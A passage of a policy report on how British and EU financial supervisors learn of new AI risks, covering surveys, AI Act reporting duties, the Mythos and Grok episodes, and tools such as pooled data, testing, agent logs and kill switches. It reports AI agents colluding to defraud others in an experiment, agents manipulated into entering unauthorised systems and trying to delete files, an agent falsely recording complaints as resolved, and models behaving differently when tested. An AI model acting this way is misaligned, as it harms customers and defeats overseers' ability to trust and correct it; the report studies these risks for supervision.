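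Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate fraud in *When AI Agents Collude Online*. They placed ten malicious agents among 100 ordinary ones on a simulated social network and told the ten to persuade as many of the others as possible to send money. The malicious agents could decide whether to cooperate. When they ran on DeepSeek-R1, they defrauded 41 of the 100. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they defrauded 17, although they succeeded in a slightly larger share of their private conversations (64% compared with 60%). The DeepSeek agents defrauded more people because they promoted each other's posts and so reached more victims.

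The victims were also AI agents, which may have been easier or harder to fool than people. The researchers instructed the agents to commit fraud, so the experiment shows what criminals could do with such agents, not what a bank's agents would do unprompted. Deliberate fraud is the easiest of the three problems to investigate afterwards, because investigators can read the messages if the platform has kept them. But while the fraud is under way, a bank that sees only its own customer's payment has little reason to connect it with nine other accounts.

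Agents working for a single firm can also fail as a group without bad intent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams often acted less safely, largely because each agent checked less and left problems for the others. Letting the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but putting one of them in charge of safety did. A firm that tested each agent alone would miss this failure, and so would a regulator that relied on the firm's tests.

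In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four situations in which users shared a limited resource. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Regulators could not simply have all competitors share one pricing agent, however, because that agent would do openly what the Justice Department accused RealPage of doing.

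## How do the UK and the EU learn of new AI risks today?

Supervisors can look for patterns across AI agents only if they know which firms use agents, and for what. British financial authorities mostly find this out by asking firms. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report certain facts unprompted, but EU lawmakers have postponed the duties that matter most to banks.

### A survey every two years

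The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years. The share of respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and to 86% in 2026. The two authorities published the latest survey on 26 October, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports its main results. In that survey, 196 firms responded, and 105 of them also answered detailed questions about AI agents.

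| What firms use agents for | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any purpose | 80% |
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The bottom row represents about two firms. Few firms use agents for sensitive decisions either. No more than 9% used them, or expected to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

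About 84 firms make up the headline figure of 80%. The share of all respondents with agents could be anywhere from 43%, if none of the 91 firms that skipped the detailed questions had them, to 89%, if all of them did. The FCA regulates more than 40,000 firms, so about one in 200 took part, although a few large banks and insurers serve most customers. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms.

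In July 2026 the Mills Review noted that agentic AI had been "effectively absent" from related surveys two years earlier and that more than half of industry respondents were now piloting or deploying it. That comparison seems to combine two surveys, the 2024 British one and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide one, published as *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Part of the jump may therefore reflect different firms and questions. Agents may also have been absent in 2024 because the British survey had no separate category for them. In that survey, the Bank and the FCA did ask how much firms let AI decide, and firms described 2% of their uses as fully autonomous. The October results still leave little doubt that agents spread quickly afterwards.

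A survey of this kind is slow by design. Suppose that the regulators collect answers every *T* months and need *d* months to publish them. A practice that begins at a random moment will appear in print after an average of

*T*/2 + *d*

months, and after *T* + *d* months at worst. If *T* is 24 and *d* is 4, an invented but plausible figure, the average is 16 months and the maximum 28. Meanwhile the technology changes. Mills cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete. In March 2024, leading models could finish software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, succeeding roughly half the time. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, 180 times as long, and less than one survey cycle had passed. Banks adopt technology much more slowly than that, but a questionnaire written for one generation of systems may not suit the next.

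The survey is better at showing how much firms depend on outside suppliers. They provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. No single firm could have worked out these shares. The survey shows much less about failures, because a firm can report only the failures it knows about. Almost all of the 105 firms had a company-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. A third of respondents complained that they could not see enough of how their suppliers' AI worked.

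### "Wait and see"

Before the survey appeared, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January after an inquiry of almost a year, had already accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The MPs were worried about opaque decisions on credit and insurance, misleading advice from chatbots, fraud, cyberattacks, herding in markets and reliance on a few American technology companies. They concluded that regulators were leaving firms to work out for themselves how the rules applied to AI.

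The Committee wanted the authorities to use the existing regime more actively and, as the law firm HFW points out, did not ask for an AI-specific one. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the Committee also gave the FCA until the end of the year to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee.

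| The Committee's demand | Reply, April 2026 | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCA guidance by the end of 2026 | Existing rules already cover AI | Examples of good and poor practice in October, a page on agents in November |
| AI-specific stress tests | The Bank is analysing scenarios and simulating herding | Scenario work under way |
| Oversight of major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026 | First decisions expected that year | Four suppliers named in July, nine by November |

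Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the “wait and see” label. The FCA pointed to a year of extensive contact with industry, its testing services for firms and the forthcoming Mills Review, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

The Bank gave the most detailed reply, in Breeden's (2026) *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Besides the survey, the Bank's sources of information include a standing forum with industry called the AI Consortium, three round tables with banks and insurers, two more with chief risk officers, supervisors' routine conversations with firms, and work with the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its market intelligence staff also talk to firms outside the regulatory perimeter.

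The Bank was doing a lot, so the Committee's label was unfair if it meant that the Bank was idle. The Bank had also named herding among trading agents as a danger before anyone could show that it had happened, and was building simulations to find out when it might. But almost every source in the letter is a voluntary conversation, and none is a report that firms must make about a particular kind of AI failure.

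Breeden also wrote that, on the available evidence, financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow rapidly. The October survey is broadly consistent with this, since so few firms had given agents much autonomy. The Bank's judgement was therefore probably right, but it relied on a 2024 survey and on what firms had chosen to discuss since.

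The authorities have partly met the Committee's deadlines. In July the Treasury put Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle under financial oversight as critical suppliers (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). By mid-November it had added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). On 1 December the FCA updated its examples of good and poor practice, which help firms that want to behave well but give the FCA no new information.

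### The FCA's page on agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA addressed AI agents directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms that plan to offer agents in Britain. According to Albu, the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale. A company that offers such an agent may need FCA authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider.

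A company can also start to need authorisation after launch. An app that begins by explaining mortgages might later compare them, recommend one and fill in the application. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that companies should reassess whether they need authorisation as they add functions. The FCA says it will keep assessing these services as they change. But the company will usually know about a new function first, and if it wrongly believes it doesn't need authorisation, it has no reason to think it should tell the FCA.

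Authorised firms have to prepare for customers who send an AI agent in their place, but for now they need only consider how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. This work could eventually produce useful records. If banks marked every payment ordered by an agent, the FCA could compare how often these and other payments go wrong, which is impossible while they look the same. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA is planning a framework that would cover agents' identity and authority.

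The FCA expects to learn more from a "policy sprint" with firms and technology companies and from businesses that use its testing services. These methods suit a market that is just forming, because companies with a product to launch want to know whether it is legal. Like the ICO's workshops, they will miss companies that prefer not to ask the regulator.

### Who told the banks about Mythos?

Breeden's reply to MPs on the Bank's behalf was dated 1 April. Six days later Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. *Fortune* had revealed the model's existence in late March, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement where outsiders could read it.

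Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

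American financial authorities reacted first. Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials, and on the day of the announcement Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the model. On 12 April the *Financial Times* reported that the Bank of England, the FCA and the British Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges.

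AISI published the results of its own tests of Mythos on 13 April. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had ever completed that attack. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-run bank. But the tests gave British officials evidence that did not come from the company selling the model.

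Britain was lucky to have AISI, but AISI's access to such models depends on developers' cooperation. *Politico* reported that most European cybersecurity agencies had no access to Mythos that month, even though the EU, unlike Britain, has a law on advanced AI. No law required Anthropic to warn the Bank or the FCA. JPMorganChase, which both regulators supervise in Britain, may well have known about the model before they did.

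Cyberattacks using AI were not a qualitatively new risk. The Bank had listed them among its four main AI concerns, and a task force of authorities and firms had already published two scenarios for banks to rehearse. But the ability arrived surprisingly quickly. Scenarios prepared in advance shorten the response lag, even when the detection lag depends on others, because banks already know whom to call and which systems to protect first. In the October survey, 57% of respondents rated the risk of large-scale attacks using AI as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be at that level within one to three years. The Bank, its supervisory arm and the FCA issued further guidance on cyber resilience in November.

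About six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the first known meeting between financial authorities and banks. That is fast compared with the FSA or the Dutch tax authority, and no serious attack had yet forced the authorities to act. But they had this warning because the developer found the danger, disclosed it and held back the model. If a less cautious developer had released a similar model without comment, the authorities could have learned of its abilities from a series of cyberattacks.

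### What must companies report under the AI Act?

The AI Act makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Its most unusual duty concerns the largest general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, or once it knows that it will. A common estimate of the calculations needed is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

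where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations and so cross the line. The developer can do this sum before training begins. Unlike a complaint or an incident report, the notification does not depend on anyone having suffered harm or noticed anything strange.

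Developers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days for incident reports, depending on the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

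Independent experts on the Act's scientific panel provide a third route, which does not depend on the developer. They can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model. In most of the historical cases, outsiders noticed the problem first and had to persuade an authority to listen, so a formal channel for them is a sensible reform. However, the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the experts still need evidence, which may exist only inside a company if the failure is hidden.

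Banks and insurers will mostly deal with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that price life and health insurance. A provider that learns of a serious incident will have to report it within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. Reports about AI that banks use in their regulated business will normally go to the national financial supervisor.

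None of this works yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The reporting duty is still in the law, but it has little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

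The EU already has a faster reporting duty that is not specific to AI. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, a bank must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. This applies whether the cause is a flood, a hacker or an AI agent.

| Duty or channel | Who reports | What triggers a report | Time allowed | State in December 2026 |
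|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and FCA survey | Financial firms | A question | About two years between surveys | Fourth survey published |
| DORA | EU financial firms | A major technology incident | 24 hours at most | In force |
| AI Act, notification | Developers of the largest models | Amount of computation | Two weeks | In force |
| AI Act, incidents with large models | The same developers | Serious harm | Promptly; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force |
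| AI Act, expert alert | Scientific panel | Suspicion of a concrete risk | None | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days | Waiting for 2027 and 2028 |

Even when all these duties apply, they will miss many failures that might worry a financial supervisor. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A credit system that discriminates by ethnicity would qualify. The hypothetical lending agent that turned away agency nurses because of their long bank statements might not, since no law protects people for having several employers. Trading and the pricing of savings accounts are not on the high-risk list, so agents that learned to keep prices high together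 would probably not trigger a report either. DORA would cover an agent that stopped a bank's payments, but it is unlikely to cover one that misled customers while running smoothly.

### Sexual images as a test of both systems

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

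The episode is a useful comparison because the same product caused the same harm in Britain and the EU at the same time. Neither Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates online services by what they let users do, nor the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI specifically, covered it properly.

| | Mythos | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2026, first internal use | By May 2025; mass use from late December 2025 |
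| First outside warning | March 2026, press report on a leaked draft | May 2025, technology press |
| Authority's recognition | April 2026, American and then British authorities | January 2026, Ofcom and the European Commission |
| Effective restraint | April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from the public | January 2026, partial limits by X |
| Cost | No reliable estimate | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days |
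| Who found it | The developer | Users and journalists |

Regulators noticed the harm from Grok's images when it became too large and public to miss. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, responded quickly to the wave of images in December, contacting X on 5 January 2026 and opening a formal investigation a week later. But there had been warnings about eight months earlier. The Children's Commissioner for England had called for a ban on "nudification" apps in April 2025, and the website *404 Media* had reported in May that Grok would undress women on request, though not fully.

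The investigation also exposed a gap in Ofcom's powers. Ofcom could investigate X because users share content there, but in February it said that it could not investigate xAI over illegal images that people made in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or can produce pornography, and the duties for pornography are mainly about checking users' ages. Parliament wrote the Act with services that spread content between people in mind, whereas the Grok app created an image for one person.

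In February the British government responded by bringing into force an offence of creating sexual images of adults without their consent, which Parliament had passed the year before. It also promised to ban nudification tools and bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The FCA welcomed the promise about chatbots in its reply to the Treasury Committee, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Covering all chatbots might help with illegal content such as fraud, but it would not make a chatbot's bad financial advice regulated advice.

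The EU had a similar gap. The AI Act already banned several practices, including some kinds of manipulation and social scoring, but not the making of sexual images of real people. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include such a ban. The European Parliament and national governments added one after the Grok episode, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the wave of images began. It covers AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and systems whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such output.

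X acted before lawmakers did. It limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still made such images in some cases. Pressure from many governments, a few of which had blocked Grok entirely, probably influenced X more than any particular statute.

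Of the EU's laws, the Digital Services Act came closest to giving advance notice. It regulates large platforms whatever technology they use, and requires them to assess the risks before launching a feature that could greatly change the risks on their service. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok and sent the Commission the required report. The Commission could have received such a report before it saw the first image. The Online Safety Act also requires a fresh risk assessment before a major change, but Ofcom generally sees the assessment only if it asks.

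### Do reporting duties matter more than naming AI?

These comparisons give some support to the view that a regulator's information depends more on who has to report than on whether the law mentions AI. DORA does not single out AI, but under it supervisors hear of a failure within a day. The AI Act names AI in almost every article, but banks will not start reporting incidents under it for at least a year. The fastest legal route to a warning about Grok was a law on platforms, and Mythos came to light without any reporting duty.

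A duty to report does not help much if nobody has noticed the problem. The detection lag D has three parts:

D = A + N + P,

where A is the time until the company becomes aware of the failure, N the time it takes to notify the authority, and P the time the authority needs to recognise the report as a problem. A reporting deadline limits only N. In the example of the lending agent, the bank learned of its mistake from a newspaper after 18 months. A 15-day deadline would have produced a report two weeks after the FCA could have read the same article. If the bank had instead been required to compare approval rates between groups of applicants each month, including by number of employers, A could have been about one month.

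A reporting duty on its own might lengthen A by giving firms another reason not to look for problems. The AI Act partly guards against this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but that duty also does not apply until 2027 and 2028. Britain's Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor outcomes for customers, without mentioning AI. The FCA could make that requirement more specific, for example by asking every lender for refusal rates by group. Those figures would be useful whether an AI agent or a loan officer made the decisions.

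However, regulators cannot get some information through technology-neutral rules. A neutral rule could not have required developers to notify the Commission before training a model above a certain size, because the trigger is a fact about AI. Nor could it require disclosure of the name and version of the model behind a bank's agent, which the FCA would need to find every firm affected by a known flaw. A regulator can learn about harm without naming AI, but to learn about a dangerous ability before it causes harm, it has to specify that ability or rely on a developer to volunteer the information, as Anthropic did.

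## Which supervisory tools could detect new risks sooner?

Supervisors could compare firms, test AI systems themselves and make agents easier to trace, without waiting for a firm to notice and report a failure. Other tools reveal little but stop the damage sooner, which matters as much as early detection when harm grows quickly. Several of these tools are still proposals.

| Tool | What it could reveal | Mainly shortens | State in December 2026 |
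|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data on outcomes | Small faults that many firms share | Detection | Proposed |
| Live Testing | Faults in one firm's system | Detection | In use, voluntary |
| Model assessment by the FCA | Weaknesses of a model before firms depend on it | Detection | Proposed |
| Market simulations | Herding and tacit coordination | Detection | Experimental for AI agents |
| Agent identifiers and logs | Which agent acted, and where else it runs | Both | Some banks keep them |
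| Powers over critical suppliers | Disruption at a supplier that many firms use | Both | In force |
| Human approval triggers | Unusual actions by an agent | Response | Voluntary guidance |
| Market-wide kill switch for AI | Nothing by itself | Response | Under discussion |

### Pooling results from many firms

The Mills Review proposes an "agentic supervisory model", in which the FCA would use its own AI agents to follow results across many firms almost as they happen. Firms would send structured data more continuously instead of filing periodic returns, and the FCA's agents would sort it, check it against the rules, draft requests for information and flag unusual patterns. Human supervisors would still make the key decisions. On the review's spectrum of autonomy, the agents could prepare actions for people to approve but could not act while people only observed.

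Much of this would only speed up existing work, but comparing complaints, prices, customer outcomes and trading data across firms, and checking where firms depend on the same models, could reveal new risks. Mills argues that after an update to a widely used model, each firm may see a signal too faint to act on.

A simple example shows how faint. Suppose that 50 insurers use the same model to decide claims, and each makes 2,000 decisions a month. Normally 2.0% of the decisions are wrong, and an update raises this to 2.3%. If a firm makes *n* decisions and a share *p* of them are wrong, chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about

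√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

| | One firm | Fifty firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions expected before the update | 40 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions expected after it | 46 | 2,300 |
| Normal variation | About 6 | About 44 |
| Increase divided by variation | 1.0 | 6.8 |

Even without the update, a single firm would see 46 or more wrong decisions in about one month out of five, so its managers would have no reason to investigate. Across all 50 firms, an increase of 300 would almost never happen by chance.

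Pooling also saves time. If an inquiry starts when errors rise by three times their normal variation, detecting that rise takes about 19,600 decisions. One firm would need ten months to collect them, and by then the update would have caused about 3,000 extra wrong decisions across the 50 firms. Together, the firms would collect enough in six days, after about 60 extra wrong decisions.

The example assumes that nothing else changed. A winter storm could bring in difficult claims and raise the error rate at every insurer, so the FCA would want to compare these firms with others that use a different model, which requires knowing which model each firm uses. It needs the same information if only five of the 50 firms use the updated model, because the pool would then contain just 30 extra wrong decisions against a normal variation of 44. For those five firms alone, the normal variation would be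 14, so 30 extra wrong decisions would justify a phone call.

Pooled data can reveal only outcomes that someone measures correctly. If 50 banks used the hypothetical lending agent that rejected agency nurses, their combined approval rate would clearly fall, but that rate would not show which applicants were being rejected or whether they should have been. If an agent falsely recorded complaints as resolved, its false entries would enter the pool, and adding more of them would make regulators more confident in a wrong result. For tacit coordination, pooled data could show prices rising after firms adopted agents, as the German petrol data did, but there may be no unaffected firms left for comparison.

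Some experimental evidence suggests that pooling data helps detect unfamiliar patterns. In Project Hertha, published in 2025, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements simulated payments among 1.8 million accounts. Analysing the whole payment system helped banks find 12% more of the accounts used by criminals than they found separately. The improvement was 26% for criminal behaviour that was new to the system. But the researchers invented both the payments and the crimes, and real criminals would adapt.

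False alarms are a serious objection, because a supervisor looking for any kind of fault must make many comparisons. If the FCA compared 200 products across 50 groups of customers, it would make 10,000 comparisons a month. With the alarm set at three times the normal variation, chance alone would trigger about 13 false alarms a month. At five times, it would trigger one in about 29 years. The fault at 50 insurers would easily exceed this stricter threshold, but the fault at five would not. Real data also vary more than this formula allows. The FCA would therefore have to choose between missing faults in small groups and using staff time to investigate false alarms. Mills adds that badly chosen thresholds could discourage firms from trying anything new.

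Cost and privacy are manageable problems. In the example, each insurer sends the FCA two numbers a month and no customer names. Unexpected questions, such as how applicants with several employers fared, require individual records, but these could stay with the firms. The FCA could send every firm the same question and collect only the counts. Someone would still have to get 50 firms to define a wrong decision in the same way, which would be hardest for small firms. Mills suggests giving small firms simpler systems and more time.

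### Testing before and after launch

The FCA opened its AI Lab in October 2024. In the lab's AI Live Testing service, firms that are nearly ready to launch an AI system work with the FCA and a technical partner on how to test and use it safely. The first group of firms, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA can learn how a system behaves before customers have reason to complain, which few of its other channels allow. However, firms volunteer and choose which systems to bring, and the FCA does not appear to have published how many faults the service has found.

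Small trials also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a bank tries an agent on 3,000 customers and sees no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 1,000 failures among a million customers.

Case studies of firms' own tests show that testing can catch faults in AI systems before launch, but nobody has published how many faults similar tests missed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published guidance on AI for financial firms on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports one of the guidance's case studies, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The June draft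 of the same guidance described a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business after tests showed that the model did not consistently beat the bank's existing method, and that its training data did not resemble the data it would meet in use.

A test result may also stop being valid when the supplier updates the model. The FSB's draft therefore recommends repeating the original tests during use. This could have exposed the fault in the hypothetical lending agent quickly. Suppose the bank had kept 1,000 old applications, 40 of them from people with several employers, and rerun them through the agent after every update. Approvals among those 40 would have fallen from 24 to 12. Even if the agent had also changed its decisions on ten borderline applicants outside this group, more than half of the 22 changed decisions would have involved just 4% of the applicants.

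Unlike comparing monthly totals, rerunning the same applications doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which group to examine. An analyst can read the applications whose results changed and look for what they have in common. The bank could have learned of the problem within days instead of 18 months if it had stored the full bank statements and put them through the supplier's shortening step again. It would also have needed to know that the model had changed, or to run the test every week.

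Mills also wants the AI Lab to assess models itself as well as relying on what firms and suppliers report. The FCA would look especially at new kinds of model before firms built essential services on them, and would publish lessons without certifying any product. One assessment could help every firm that uses the model. AISI's tests of Mythos and its study of cheating have already shown that a public body can find things that matter to banks. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The FCA would also need developers' cooperation to examine a model before its release.

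### Simulating many firms at once

Testing each bank's agent separately cannot show what 20 banks' agents will do together. The Bank of England found a related problem with human traders in an exercise it ran in 2023 and 2024. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms an imaginary market shock and asked how they would respond. It then told them how their combined responses had affected the market and asked again. Some firms expected to borrow more from banks against their bonds than the banks were willing to lend, which no firm could have discovered from its own plan.

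Breeden wants to apply the same idea to AI agents. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on Project Logos, which runs language-model agents in a simulated market. They hope to find out which design features lead agents to herd. The same simulations could test whether designers can make agents consider public goals, such as stable markets, as well as their owner's profit.

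Software is easier to simulate than people in one respect, because researchers can run an agent through a crisis a thousand times, whereas staff in the earlier exercise had to predict what they would do. The results are reliable only if the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use, including in their instructions and limits, which firms may regard as trade secrets. Project Logos has so far provided a method, but it is too early to treat it as evidence about real markets.

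The AI-specific stress tests that MPs have requested would check something narrower, such as whether banks could continue to pay customers if a shared model failed for two days. Such a test starts from a failure that somebody has already imagined, so it is unlikely to reveal a qualitatively new one. It would mostly shorten the response lag R, because a bank that has rehearsed a shutdown knows which services to move to other systems and whom to call. The Bank could adapt the stress tests it already runs for cyberattacks and operational failures.

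### Knowing which agent did what

When one bank finds a fault in an agent, supervisors need to know which other firms use the same model. According to the FSB's draft, some large banks already keep a central inventory of their AI systems, while others with fewer systems use spreadsheets. For agents, some banks also record an identifier, the tools the agent can use and the limits on its actions. A few "certify" an agent for certain tasks and record that permission in the inventory.

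These inventories belong to the banks. If the FCA had the right to search them, or received a short extract from each, it could find every affected firm in hours. It could also compare users and non-users of a model, as the pooled data require.

The FSB's draft recommends logging an agent's main steps, the data and tools it used, and how it interpreted success. It gives the example of an agent that queries databases it does not need for its task. A log of those queries could reveal misuse even if the customer gets the right result. The draft also recommends logging a model's chain of thought, though this often omits shortcuts the model took.

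Mills recommends a common framework of identity and authority for agents that act on behalf of consumers. Each agent would carry a mandate, which a bank could check, stating whom it acts for, what it may do and when its permission ends. If an agent with a £500 limit tried to move £5,000, the receiving bank could refuse without knowing why the agent had tried. Mills would prefer to build the framework into the FCA's work on Open Finance, which will let customers share financial data between companies, but acknowledges that agents may spread before it is ready.

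Incident reports could also cover near misses. In its draft, the FSB asks firms to investigate these themselves and refine their controls, but a strange event at one bank may make sense only when compared with similar events at others. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If banks could report odd behaviour by AI agents on similar terms, analysts might recognise a new kind of failure before it caused a loss. Confidentiality would reduce firms' incentive to stay ignorant of problems, though they could still report only what they had noticed.

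### Reaching the suppliers

The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the British financial system. The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then demand information from it, commission an outside review and set rules for the services it provides to financial firms. The company must test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms. As a last resort, the regulators can restrict or ban its services to financial firms.

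These powers, which now apply to nine companies, should shorten both lags when a cloud service fails, because regulators will hear directly from the supplier instead of having to combine accounts from dozens of banks. They are less suited to detecting changes in a model's behaviour. A supplier whose update raised the rate of wrong decisions from 2.0% to 2.3% would have suffered no disruption and might not know how its customers' decisions had turned out. Regulators could ask suppliers to announce model updates in advance so that banks know when to repeat their tests.

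Most of the important suppliers have their headquarters abroad, and the Clearview case showed that a European order may have little effect on a company with no business in Europe. Cloud companies have more to lose, because they sell to British banks and want to keep doing so. A threat to restrict those sales is credible in principle, but banks may depend so heavily on a supplier that regulators would hesitate to carry it out. A developer whose model reaches banks through another company's cloud may also fall outside the regime, because the Treasury names companies one by one.

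### Approval triggers and kill switches

The FSB strengthened its guidance on agents between June and October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version calls for closer human oversight of riskier uses and tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The final version also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because firms rely heavily on colleagues, conscience and fear of dismissal to keep employees in check, and these may not restrain agents.

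An approval trigger can prevent harm even if nobody understands the fault, but only if it measures the right thing. Suppose a person must approve every payment above £10,000. An agent that wrongly sends 5,000 payments of £200 would lose £1 million without needing approval. A second trigger, at a total of £50,000 an hour to new recipients, would stop the agent after 250 such payments to new recipients within an hour.

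Reviewers may also approve whatever they see. The FSB's draft tells firms to investigate reviewers who always agree with the agent, but a reviewer who approves 99.9% of requests may be careless or may be checking an agent that rarely makes mistakes. A bank could find out which by occasionally inserting a faulty request, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

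None of the FSB's 12 practices is binding. That flexibility makes sense while good practice is changing so quickly, but supervisors learn nothing from a voluntary trigger unless firms have to report how often it fires. A sudden rise in approval requests at many banks could be an early sign that a shared model has changed.

Hong Kong is at a similar stage. In November 2026 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, consulted them on a discussion paper about governing AI agents. Paul Chan, the financial secretary, said that institutions remain responsible for the tasks carried out by the agents they deploy, according to Now財經's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026). British regulators use the same principle of liability.

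The authority is also studying agents more directly. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) describes a new project on agents that shop, manage companies' cash or pay other machines, and on how to establish their identity and what they are authorised to do. *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, as of August, 30 financial institutions had joined a Hong Kong programme to test 36 uses of AI under supervision, including fraud prevention. These projects may yield useful evidence, but their existence does not show that they detect failures sooner. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the discussion paper, though smaller banks could find it hard to govern their models.

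A market-wide kill switch for AI would go further than any of these measures. In the speech, Breeden said simulations could help to answer several questions, including whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound more advanced than it was in the speech.

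Such a switch would shorten the response but not the time it takes to detect a fault. In the earlier example of payment agents that misdirect transfers, the FCA's 8-hour response alone took longer than the 6 hours before losses became serious. If a switch cut the response to five minutes, supervisors would have almost 6 hours to detect the fault, but the first bank's report, which came after 16 hours, would still be too late.

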